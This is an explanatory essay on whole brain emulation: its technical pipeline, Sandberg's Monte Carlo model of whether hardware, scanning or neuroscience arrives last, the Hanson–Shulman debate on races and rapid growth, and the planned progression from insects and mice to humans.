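# The order of arrival in brain emulation: animals, humans and brain-inspired AI

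## What brain emulation is and what it requires

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. If the model were faithful enough, it would behave essentially as the original brain would have. Science fiction writers call this "uploading". The standard technical account is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007.

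Nobody has yet built a model that meets a strict definition of brain emulation, even for a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Their reasons for doing so differ. Many neuroscientists want a brain they can experiment on at will, and clinicians want to test treatments on an emulation before trying them on patients. Others hope for AI with an architecture like the human brain's, or for a copy of themselves that outlives their body.

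### Emulation, simulation and AI

The word comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing its low-level functions. A simulation matches what a system does, seen from outside. An emulation also matches the chain of causes inside. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference formally. Let a system S have a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by a rule f and produces outputs O by a rule g:

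x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system T, with its own rules F and G, simulates S if, starting from nearly the same state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. T emulates S if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This second condition rules out systems whose outputs match only because G compensates for a different internal mechanism.

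Requiring an emulation to match a brain's behavior exactly is too strict, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with tiny initial differences will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation may then behave differently from the original, as long as the original could have behaved that way.

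Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

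Language models belong to conventional AI, which uses machine learning and engineering without copying brains. Schons points out in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that their "neural networks" have very little in common with brain tissue. Neuromorphic AI is somewhere between conventional AI and brain emulation. Its builders take a principle or component from brains, such as the rule by which a patch of cortex learns, and use it in a machine that doesn't copy any particular person's brain. (Neuromorphic chips are different. They are hardware with a brain-like layout, which could run any of these systems.) Either kind of AI would count as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, if it could do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. An emulated human could presumably do that work too, but it would have one person's memories and skills.

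### From tissue to a running model

A neuron is a cell that collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal down a fibre called an axon. In vertebrates the signal is usually a spike, a brief electrical pulse. Axons meet other neurons at synapses, where a spike typically releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and long-term memory depends on plasticity, the way their strength changes with use. In one much-studied form, the change depends on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. Without plasticity, Sandberg and Bostrom write, an emulation would resemble a "severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new memories. An emulation therefore needs the brain's wiring, the present strength of each connection, and the rules by which those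 strengths change.

In Zanichelli and colleagues' version of the pipeline, researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal, both to learn how the cells respond and to collect data for checking the finished model. The next stage destroys the brain. Technicians fix it chemically, remove it, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every section, usually with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the images must resolve details of around 5 nanometres. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct places where it has split one neuron or merged two. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

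Running a connectome requires a brain model, which specifies how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes and, for each synapse, its strength, whether it excites or inhibits, its time course and how it changes. Electron microscopy shows little of the molecules that determine these properties. For example, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor, but they look just like working ones in micrographs. Modellers can try to infer the missing values from the shapes of cells or the genes they express. They can also use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue and labels its proteins. Or they can tune the model until it reproduces recordings from the living animal, but this can give the wrong values because quite different settings of a neuron's ion channels can yield the same activity. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating these parameters the hardest and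 least understood step in interpreting a scan, and Zanichelli and colleagues still consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem.

The last stage gives the brain model a body and an environment. People who lose sensation or movement for a few days begin to show mental deficits, so a human emulation would need both sensation and movement for any long run. The brain model sends motor signals to a simulated body, which acts in a simulated environment and sends sensory signals back. A robot could replace the simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect this stage to be difficult, because they estimate that simulating a convincing world for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would use. They are more wary of the spinal cord, which also learns. If the scan left it out, the emulation might spend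 months of subjective time virtually paralysed while it adapted to a generic replacement. Scanning the cord as well would add very little work, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap assumes that one can copy a brain by knowing its components and how they affect one another, without knowing how the whole produces thought. On this view, the builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules that determine how its state changes from one moment to the next. Suppose that rhythmic firing across the cortex binds colour and shape into a single perceived object. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their connections, then a correct model of those will produce it, even if the builders don't know what the rhythm does.

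Brain emulation requires some level of detail below which a summary will do, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up without following each atom, and a programmer can think about bits while ignoring the currents in a chip. In turbulent fluids, however, events at the smallest scale continually affect the largest, so predicting the flow requires modeling all of it. If brains turned out to be like turbulence, Sandberg and Bostrom concede, emulation would be infeasible. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision, which is a reason to model neurons individually but not much of a reason to model molecules.

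The bet also requires that whatever matters in brain activity is computable, that scientists can understand the components well enough to model them, and that somebody can build a machine large enough to run the model. A project would still need some understanding of function, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim otherwise. Modellers need theories to decide which data matter, and they need some idea of what a brain region does to notice when their copy of it has gone wrong.

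The order of arrival depends partly on how much understanding emulation requires. If the bet holds fully, a team could finish an emulation without learning anything new about how to design an intelligent machine. If it holds only in part, the team will have to learn some of the brain's working principles along the way, and other people could use those principles in AI before the emulation is ready.

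### How much detail, and how much computing

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted a scale of eleven levels of detail from John Fiala, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop. A level 1 model represents the mind as a set of high-level modules, and a level 11 model includes quantum interactions. Coarse models require more understanding, because the modeller must already know what each large piece computes, while fine models require more data and computing power. The table gives their 2008 estimates for a human brain running at normal speed. The years show when a million dollars would buy the processing power. The earlier year applies if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and the later year applies if they followed the trend for ordinary computers.

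| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable at $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in each small compartment of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044–2087 |
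| 7 | The same, plus proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | The same, plus the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 |

For comparison, Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had just passed 10^15 operations per second when the roadmap came out. Sandberg and Bostrom describe their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and the dates assume that computers would keep improving at the same rate as they were then. Some of the arithmetic is also rough. For level 4 they list 10^15 connections, ten operations each and a thousand steps per second, which multiply to 10^19, not the 10^18 they print.

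An informal poll at the workshop on which level would be enough produced what Sandberg and Bostrom call a consensus on levels 4 to 6, with a scan that resolves 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants thought that coarser models might do, and two others that the first emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9. Fiala held that level 4 was the least that could capture an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary. The acknowledgements name thirteen participants, so this was the opinion of a small and interested group. The agreed range is also wide. Between level 4 and level 6, the computing demand grows ten-million-fold, and the forecast date moves by 25 years on the faster trend or 45 on the slower.

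Simpler neuron models could reduce these numbers. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich devised one that reproduces most known firing patterns with 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 1,200 for the classic biophysical model by Hodgkin and Huxley. But his figures exclude dendrites and synapses, and parts of a dendrite can apparently do some computing themselves. More recent definitions tend to require more detail. Schons, who led the 2025 report, reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models with many compartments per neuron, several interacting systems of chemical signals, and connections that grow and disappear, which means at least level 5. Operations per second may also be the wrong measure, since Zanichelli and colleagues now find that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammals are memory and the links between processors.

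Brain size matters as much as the level of detail. The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues, except the human neuron count, which is the round number Sandberg and Bostrom used in 2008.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Fruit fly (adult) | 130,000–140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse (adult) | 63–70 million | 420–460 |
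| Human | about 100 billion | 1,200,000 |

A fly has roughly 450 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and a human about 1,500 times as many as the mouse. Brain volume, which determines how much tissue there is to slice and photograph, increases even more. A mouse's brain is about 10,000 times as large as a fly's, and a human's is nearly 3,000 times as large as a mouse's. The computing power needed depends mostly on the number of synapses. A mouse has about a thousandth as many as a human, and by the roadmap's method, emulating its brain would take about a thousandth of the processing power.

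An emulation needs a scan, a model and hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it unlikely that all three would mature together. The last to arrive determines the date of the first emulation, and Sandberg used a Monte Carlo model in 2014 to estimate which it will be. The order in which the work will produce results is also uncertain. An emulated mouse might come well before an emulated person, or only just before. Neuromorphic AI, built from what neuroscientists learn on the way, might come before either, and conventional AI might reach general intelligence before any of them arrive.

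## The view that the last technology to arrive decides how emulation begins

Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, argues that the last technology to arrive affects how emulation begins as well as when. If affordable hardware comes last, people will see emulation approaching for years, and the first emulations will be expensive. If neuroscience comes last, computers will have kept getting cheaper, and thousands of copies could soon follow the first working emulation. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has studied the race to build emulations and the economy that would follow.

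### What each order would mean

In a hardware-limited future, laboratories can scan a human brain and know how to turn the scan into a model, but they can't afford a computer to run it. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) expects plenty of warning in this case, because working emulations of smaller animals would show that the method works. Forecasters could also estimate the year of the first human emulation by comparing the falling price of computing with the known requirement. That emulation would use up the computing budget of a large project and would probably cost more than a human worker, so employers would have little use for it until prices fell further.

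In a scanning-limited future, the models and computers are ready, but nobody can image a whole human brain. Early scans would presumably be slow and expensive, and each would destroy the brain it copied, while copying the resulting file would cost almost nothing. Sandberg therefore thinks that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, predicts a similar population without assuming that scanning comes last. In his account, profit-seeking firms scan the smartest and most conscientious workers they can find, and perhaps 300 people become the originals of most of the trillions of emulations. So competition might limit the number of templates even if scans were plentiful. A scarcity of scans would mainly change who is copied, since the first templates would be whoever the scanning projects happened to have. Those templates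 might keep their lead, because Hanson expects early arrivals to gain experience and fill many niches.

In a neuroscience-limited future, stored scans and powerful computers exist, but models built from the scans don't work until somebody finds the missing rules. Sandberg points out that this discovery could come suddenly, perhaps after so long without progress that society has stopped watching the field.

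Most technologies improve smoothly, so a sudden jump needs an explanation. A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of online notes from 2014 on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that brain emulation could jump because it would copy a finished design. The comment compares this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps in a locked store nearby. Years of slowly improving lockpicks would yield none of it, and then one more improvement would yield a great deal. The analogy is weaker if partly correct models are useful. The same notes mention low-fidelity copies that could do some human tasks while being alien in other ways, and a series of those would give people some warning.

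### Sandberg's model

Sandberg built a Monte Carlo model to estimate how likely each order is. The model draws the uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. Each run has seven steps.

1. The program draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, which is about level 5 on the roadmap's scale, with a variance of one level. The level determines the computing requirement C, in operations per second.
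2. It draws the project's computing budget B, between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. It draws a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar will buy in year t. Sandberg fits an S-shaped curve to historical prices, picking a new random sample of the data each time so that every run has its own future. The curve climbs and eventually flattens, because he expects physical limits to end the trend. Hardware arrives in the year when M(t) × B reaches C.
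4. It picks a year within the next 30 when serious research on scanning whole brains, and on interpreting the scans, will start.
5. It adds a delay for scanning, from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, and makes any negative draw positive. Sandberg regards scanning as engineering, and he takes the decade from the effort to sequence the human genome.
6. It adds a separate delay for neuroscience to the same starting year. This distribution is much wider, with a standard deviation of 30 years, since Sandberg considers the interpretation of scans the hardest part to predict.
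7. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios. Among those that reached emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080. Only 2.4% did so before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases, scanning in 8% and neuroscience in 35%.

These dates apply only if emulation "ever arrives". In 20% of the scenarios, the price curve flattened too soon and no project could ever afford the hardware. With those scenarios included, the chance of an emulation before 2064 is about 40%. Even that is too high, because Sandberg assumes that the scientific problem has a solution. If brains are not computable, or no scan can capture what matters, emulation will never arrive, and he saw no way to estimate the probability of that.

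The results depend heavily on the price curve, and Sandberg tried three. The main one uses prices Koh and Magee published in 2006, and an earlier one uses data the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. The third replaces the S-shaped curve with an exponential, which never flattens.

| Price curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which hardware never suffices | Last to arrive (hardware / scanning / neuroscience) |
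|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, 2006 data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% / 8% / 35% |
| S-shaped, 2001 data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% / 17% / 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Usually hardware |

Neuroscience seems to be the main obstacle on the older data, and hardware on the newer data. Most of this difference comes from leaving out the failed runs. If every run in which hardware never suffices also counts as a case where hardware was the obstacle, hardware's share is about 65% of all runs on the newer data and 67% on the older, while neuroscience's share is 28% and 25%. The two versions then give fairly similar results for what the main obstacle is, but they differ in how often hardware blocks emulation permanently.

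The small share for scanning follows from Sandberg's inputs. He gives scanning a delay of about a decade and lets the neuroscience delay vary three times as much, so neuroscience usually finishes later. The 8% therefore doesn't apply for anyone who expects scanning a human brain to take 40 years of engineering. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, which Sandberg suggests adding. Its only scanning date is when some machine can scan a single human brain. Without a separate date for a mouse, the model can't show how long the warning from animal emulations would last, even though Sandberg's description of hardware-limited futures relies on that warning.

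Scanning and neuroscience are also harder to separate than Sandberg's model implies. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) considered whether emulation would be possible by 2063 and named tiny probes that record from neurons inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors. Such probes would be instruments, like a scanner, but modellers would use their data to work out how neurons behave, so a shortage of probes would delay Sandberg's neuroscience date. He acknowledges that good scans would probably speed up neuroscience and vice versa, and he suggests adding this feedback to a later version of the model.

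### One scenario worked by hand

Suppose, for illustration, that a project has $10 million to spend on computing, which will be enough for one emulation in 2048. Suppose also that scanning is ready in 2037 and neuroscience in 2055. The first emulation then arrives in 2055, the latest of the three dates, so the scenario is neuroscience-limited.

By then hardware has been good enough for seven years. If the price of computing halves every two years, it has halved three and a half times:

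$10 million / 2^(7/2) = $10 million / 11.3 ≈ $0.9 million

The project could run eleven emulations on the day the first one works. It could also choose among many people, because laboratories have been able to scan human brains for eighteen years.

The outcome depends heavily on when neuroscience is ready. If it is ready in 2045, hardware comes last, and the first emulation arrives in 2048 and costs $10 million. The price would then take six or seven years to fall to $1 million. If neuroscience takes until 2065, an emulation costs about $28,000 on arrival, and the project's $10 million would be enough to run 362 of them.

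A bigger budget helps only when hardware is the obstacle. With $1 billion, the same project could afford the hardware around 2035, about thirteen years earlier, but it would still have to wait until 2055 for the neuroscience. Running the emulation slowly, an option Sandberg mentions but leaves out of the model, also helps only with hardware. At a tenth of normal speed, the emulation needs a tenth of the computing power, which would bring the hardware date forward by almost seven years. A rich government willing to talk to a very slow emulation could therefore shorten the wait considerably when hardware is the obstacle.

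### How many emulations on the first day

Sandberg defines "overshoot" as the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the technology first works. He chose that sum because he thinks an emulation at that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker. In the scenario above, the overshoot is 1.1 if neuroscience arrives in 2055 and 36 if it arrives in 2065.

When hardware comes last, overshoot can't exceed 1, because the budget is at least $1 million and has only just become sufficient. A billion-dollar project has an overshoot of 0.001. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, there is no such ceiling. The most common results in the model are below 1,000, but the top quarter begins at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16. At 10^16, $1 million would buy more than a million emulations for every person now alive. These extreme results occur when the brain needs surprisingly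 little computing and the breakthrough comes late, and Sandberg doesn't know how seriously to take them.

The hardware's owner could use the surplus to run an emulation faster instead of running more copies. Hanson assumes that the cost of an emulation will rise in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed, so the computers that run a thousand copies could run one copy a thousand times as fast. The achievable speed depends on how well engineers can split the work of one brain among many processors.

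Either way, the economy would suddenly have far more labour. Hanson argues that economies grow slowly today because factories can make machines quickly but not people. He thinks that if factories could make workers, the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, might double every month or even every week, while wages fell to the cost of running an emulation. Humans would have to live on what they owned. With a low overshoot, emulations would first replace workers in the best-paid occupations, then spread to others as hardware got cheaper. With an overshoot in the thousands, they could take over most desk jobs as fast as computers became available.

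Power demand might delay the first emulations. Sandberg combined his scenarios with the historical trend in computers' energy efficiency and found that most first emulations would use far more power than a living brain, and some would use more than the world generated in 2010. He expects the problem to be worst when hardware comes last and arrives early. If neuroscience comes last and emulation arrives late, emulations could run on very little power, because computers would have had longer to improve. The main model leaves out energy use, so it probably makes some early arrivals look more practical than they would be.

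### The price floor and other doubts

Hanson objected to the flattening price curve in an early version of the model, which used the 2001 data and had computing approach its lowest possible price by about 2040. He granted that physical limits exist and that progress will slow, but found it very implausible that the price would soon stop falling for good while computers were still much more expensive than brains, which seem far from optimal themselves. Growing minds in wombs would then stay cheaper than making them in factories for the foreseeable future. He also complained that the largest budget never grows, as though the economy had stopped growing too.

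Part of this objection can be answered, because simulating a brain's proteins and membranes may always take more resources than letting real ones do the work. Such a limit would apply to copying brains, not to artificial minds in general. Hanson's point about budgets is stronger, but bigger budgets wouldn't be enough in every scenario where emulation fails. If the largest budget grew with the world economy and doubled every 15 years, it would be about a hundred times as large after a century. That would make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power but not a billionfold one.

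Switching to Sandberg's exponential curve delays the median date for emulation from 2064 to 2115, although one might expect a curve with no floor to bring it forward. The exponential is slower because it has to fit the whole historical record, whereas the S-shaped curve can follow the rapid improvement in computers after 2000. With the exponential, hardware almost always arrives last and overshoots are mild, so someone who accepts Hanson's objection and uses this curve should expect a late and gradual start. A steeper exponential would give scanning and neuroscience a larger role in deciding when emulation begins, but Sandberg warns that anyone who chooses which years to fit can get nearly any rate of progress.

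One figure in the paper doesn't match the roadmap. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^33 instructions per second, which he equates roughly with a model that includes proteins. The roadmap's figure for such a model is about 10^26 operations per second, ten million times fewer. The mistake may be only in the paper's wording. If it is also in the program, hardware arrives much too late in every version and the hardware-limited share is too high.

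Sandberg asks readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and says that the model mostly combines his own guesses. Rerunning it 100,000 times shows precisely what those guesses imply, but doesn't make them more reliable. The model is most useful for comparing assumptions. For example, changing the price curve can move the median by half a century.

### When software is the last obstacle

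Sandberg had already considered the same ordering for AI in general with Carl Shulman in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They discuss a common argument that human-level AI will arrive before 2060 because cheap computers will match the brain's processing power within a few decades and the software will follow within another two. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argues that the weak point is the step from hardware to software. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that progress in AI depended on rare insights, each of which required earlier experiments. If so, 10,000 researchers working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 working for ten. AI has since gained a great deal from larger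 computers, so this evidence is weaker now than in 2010.

Their conclusion doesn't depend on that evidence. If software is easy, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford to run it, on one of the largest computers in the world. There won't be enough computing power for many copies, and growth will at first be limited by how fast hardware improves. If software is hard, hardware will keep improving while researchers work on it, so when they succeed they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg concludes that an early start would be gradual and a late one sharp, and that it is hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth start.

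He added that the same thing could happen with brain emulation if the neuroscience stalls. He therefore suggested that if a late, sudden breakthrough in AI is the most dangerous outcome, it might help to get emulation sooner by working harder on scanning and neuroscience, so that hardware is the last thing missing. The alternative was to slow the improvement of computers, which he doubted anyone would want to do.

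His 2014 model complicates the rule that early means gradual. Its scanning-limited and neuroscience-limited cases tend to arrive earlier than its hardware-limited ones, and many of the latest arrivals are hardware-limited. The 2010 argument assumes that the computing requirement is known and the software is late, so every extra year of waiting adds to the overshoot. But nobody knows the requirement. If emulation still hasn't arrived in 2090, the neuroscience may be difficult, or brains may need far more computing than people thought. In the second case, a late start could still be gradual. An observer would have to know which technology was missing, and the date alone wouldn't show that.

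### Races and conflict

Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, described how a race to build the first emulation might go, without asking which technology would arrive last. He assumes investors can see emulation getting closer and can estimate their chances. In his scenario, nobody funds an attempt with a 1% chance of success while it costs a trillion dollars, even though the benefit to society might justify the price. Once the cost falls below a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade and show the others what to avoid. Eventually one produces an emulation that is "clearly sane and cooperative".

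Hanson doubts that the winner would be more than about a year ahead of its nearest rival. News of its success would attract enormous investment, and he can't imagine many different ways to build an emulation, so competitors wouldn't have to start over. The leading project would try to make its emulation cheaper by cutting corners while checking that it stayed sane. It would start selling emulations once they cost much less than human workers in some profession, and even then regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. The leader could earn trillions of dollars, but Hanson sees no way for it to take over the world unless a strong world government or a powerful cartel already exists. His scenario is closest to a hardware-limited start, since the first emulation is too expensive to sell.

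Shulman replied to Hanson on the same day. Once a project can run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage, he argued, it will use emulations to improve its own software. Let s be the knowledge the project has accumulated, in researcher-years, h the amount of hardware it has, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run at that state of knowledge. Then

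ds/dt = h · e(s)

More knowledge makes emulations more efficient, and more efficient emulations produce knowledge faster. Shulman argues that with little hardware, diminishing returns may absorb each gain, while with a lot of hardware, the feedback becomes explosive. The effect of h in the equation is simpler. If the amount of hardware stays constant over time, having ten times as much produces the same series of improvements ten times as fast, so a decade of progress takes a year. Whether progress accelerates or fades depends on e(s), and nobody knows what that function looks like.

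The order of arrival matters because it determines how many emulations a given amount of hardware can run. Suppose that, in each of the two extreme versions of the worked scenario, a government gives the leading project $1 billion worth of computers. If hardware came last and an emulation costs $10 million, the project gains 100 emulated engineers, a small addition to the thousands of people it probably already employs. If neuroscience came last, in 2065, and an emulation costs $28,000, the project gains about 36,000 engineers who can work around the clock and share the same aims. Hanson's account is more plausible in the first case and Shulman's in the second.

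But a gradual start might not stay gradual for long. Hanson himself expects engineers to easily find savings of several orders of magnitude once the first emulation works. If computing prices halve every two years, a thousandfold saving equals 20 years of falling prices, and it would turn the 100 engineers into 100,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that anyone could find savings that large without understanding how the brain works. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include more detail than it needed. The roadmap's estimates are consistent with that, since a model at level 4 needs a ten-millionth of the computing of one at level 6. But a project that can barely afford its first emulation will already have made every saving it knows to be safe, so the easy gains may be smaller when hardware comes last.

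Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about war. Shulman expected any government that understood the technology to take over the leading firm, choose loyal experts as templates and use their copies to secure its power. He thought countries would need either a treaty with inspections, which he preferred, or some reason to trust the leading developer. Hanson considered these fears paranoid. He saw emulation as similar to other cost-cutting technologies, which spread because firms and nations profit from them. He added that secrets leak and that copies of one person would probably quarrel much as twins do.

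Governments would have years to negotiate if hardware were the last technology to arrive, but might have almost none if neuroscience were. In 2010, Sandberg warned that societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough and that the first group to succeed would have a large advantage, which would tempt every group to neglect safety.

Computer security would matter as well. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley have argued that emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time, and more likely to upset the balance of power if thieves can easily take it. A large overshoot would make theft more dangerous, because each stolen data centre could run a larger workforce or army. In their view, publishing the research and code would probably make emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be made secure, but might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively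 favour open research.

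## The view that emulation will climb from small animals through mammals to humans

Sandberg and Bostrom plan for researchers to emulate small animals first, then mice, and humans last, as do Zanichelli and colleagues. If emulation follows this order, a working mouse emulation will be a warning that a human one is coming. How many years of warning people get depends on how much of the work on a small brain carries over to a large one, and on whether scanning, neuroscience or hardware is the last to be ready.

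### Why start with small animals

The 2008 roadmap divides the work into two phases. In the first, laboratories develop their methods on small pieces of tissue and find out how much detail a model needs. The second begins once they have a pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a simulation with little human help. Sandberg and Bostrom expect scale to be the main problem from then on. Each of their milestones would test something new.

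| Milestone | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Part of a nervous system, such as a retina | Data from one particular brain can produce a working model |
| A worm, or another animal whose neurons are the same in every individual | The method works on a complete organism |
| A snail or an insect | The emulation behaves appropriately and can learn |
| A mouse or rat | The method can handle the anatomy of mammals |
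| A larger mammal | How well individuality, memory and skills survive, and whether there are safety problems |
| A human | People can interact with the emulation |

The plan assumes that the same tools will serve every species. This is more accurate for mapping wiring than for recording activity. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that slicing, imaging and tracing work similarly across species, so the remaining difficulties are mostly scale, cost and labour. But researchers often have to reinvent methods for recording living neurons for each animal. Some species lack the genetic tools that make neurons glow when they fire, some can't tolerate the restraint that a microscope requires, and some have neurons too deep for light to reach.

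Even the worm is difficult to emulate. When it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and no current algorithm can follow the shapes its body makes. The best recordings capture about half of its 300 neurons when it is immobilised and less than a third when it moves freely. Although biologists published its wiring in 1986, Schons expects the first success to come from a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, which have hundreds of times as many neurons. The roadmap also allowed that researchers might skip the worm, so the order doesn't depend on size alone.

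Mistakes also cost less with small brains. If software takes over the proofreading, Schons expects another fly connectome to cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while even a second human one would cost tens of billions. A laboratory could therefore repeat its work on flies many times, which matters because nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list several candidates, including direct electrical connections between neurons, the chemicals that adjust whole circuits, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. They propose collecting everything measurable from individual worms, fish and flies, then using those data to determine what an accurate model requires. They also think validated emulations of small animals will be important for justifying the much larger investment that mammals need.

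The risk of a human scan is another reason to start with animals. Scanning destroys the brain. If a team finds out afterwards that it should have labelled one more type of receptor, it can scan another mouse, but it can't scan the same person again. Volunteers and regulators would presumably want to see the method work on a mouse, and perhaps on a monkey, before anybody tried it on a person who hoped to survive as an emulation. This argument is weaker if the goal is a model of a typical human brain. The team could then use brains donated after death, so nobody's survival would depend on the result, though the team would still risk creating a damaged mind that could suffer.

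### What an emulated insect or mouse would reveal

Bostrom used the sequence for forecasting in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks it is hard to judge at present how difficult human emulation will be, but that an emulated insect would help. *Superintelligence 6*, another set of notes from the online reading group on the book, summarises his view as "emulation of an insect will make the path much clearer". Bostrom adds that an emulated mouse would allow a much more precise estimate. He is claiming that these steps would help people predict the date of human emulation, not that the date would be close. An emulated mouse might make it clear that human emulation was still 40 years away.

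How much we could learn about human emulation from an insect emulation depends on how its builders set the model's parameters. If they recorded nearly every neuron in a living fly and adjusted the model until it matched, they would show that a certain level of detail is enough for a fly. But they couldn't repeat the procedure on a mouse, because no existing technique can record most of a mouse's neurons. If they instead worked out how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and used the recordings only to check the results, their method might work on any brain that can be scanned. A forecaster should treat the second result as much stronger evidence that human emulation is achievable, even if the two emulated flies behave identically.

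Bostrom's claim about the mouse is more convincing. Anyone who emulates a mouse will have found a way to manage without complete recordings and shown that the method works on a mammal's cortex. Emulating a human would then mostly take more tissue, data and computing, whose cost forecasters can estimate.

### The dates and costs that Schons expects

Schons gives the following dates and budgets, and calls the ones for humans optimistic. The calendar years for the small animals are counted from 2026, when his essay came out.

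| Brain | Date | Cost | How far off he thinks he could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | No figure given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

The dates for the small animals rest on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses informed by trends. The later dates apply only if a small-animal emulation succeeds first. They also assume that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading, and that modellers will learn to infer how neurons behave from structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative. He doubts that AI will shorten the whole schedule much, because the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, and chemistry and physics limit how fast people can process tissue. New discoveries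 could lengthen the schedule, for example by showing that modellers need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron instead of a few.

His error bars for humans are so wide that the date is little more than a guess. A delay of 50 years would put the first human emulation in the late 2090s, and even the 20-year delay would roughly double the time between his essay and his central date. In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave similar dates of three to eight years for zebrafish and flies and probably a few decades for humans. But the article is about the 2025 report that Schons led, and one of the report's authors works at the institute, so it offers little independent support.

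Schons requires an emulation to include wiring, plasticity, some non-neuronal cells and systems such as hormones. But he expects the first emulations to be generic rather than copies of particular people, because modellers will combine data from many individuals. The roadmap calls this a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of its species. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of one particular brain's memories and skills. The difference matters for the economic forecasts. In Hanson's, firms copy their best workers, but a generic human emulation might have to learn a language and a trade before it could replace a worker.

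### From mouse to human when hardware comes last

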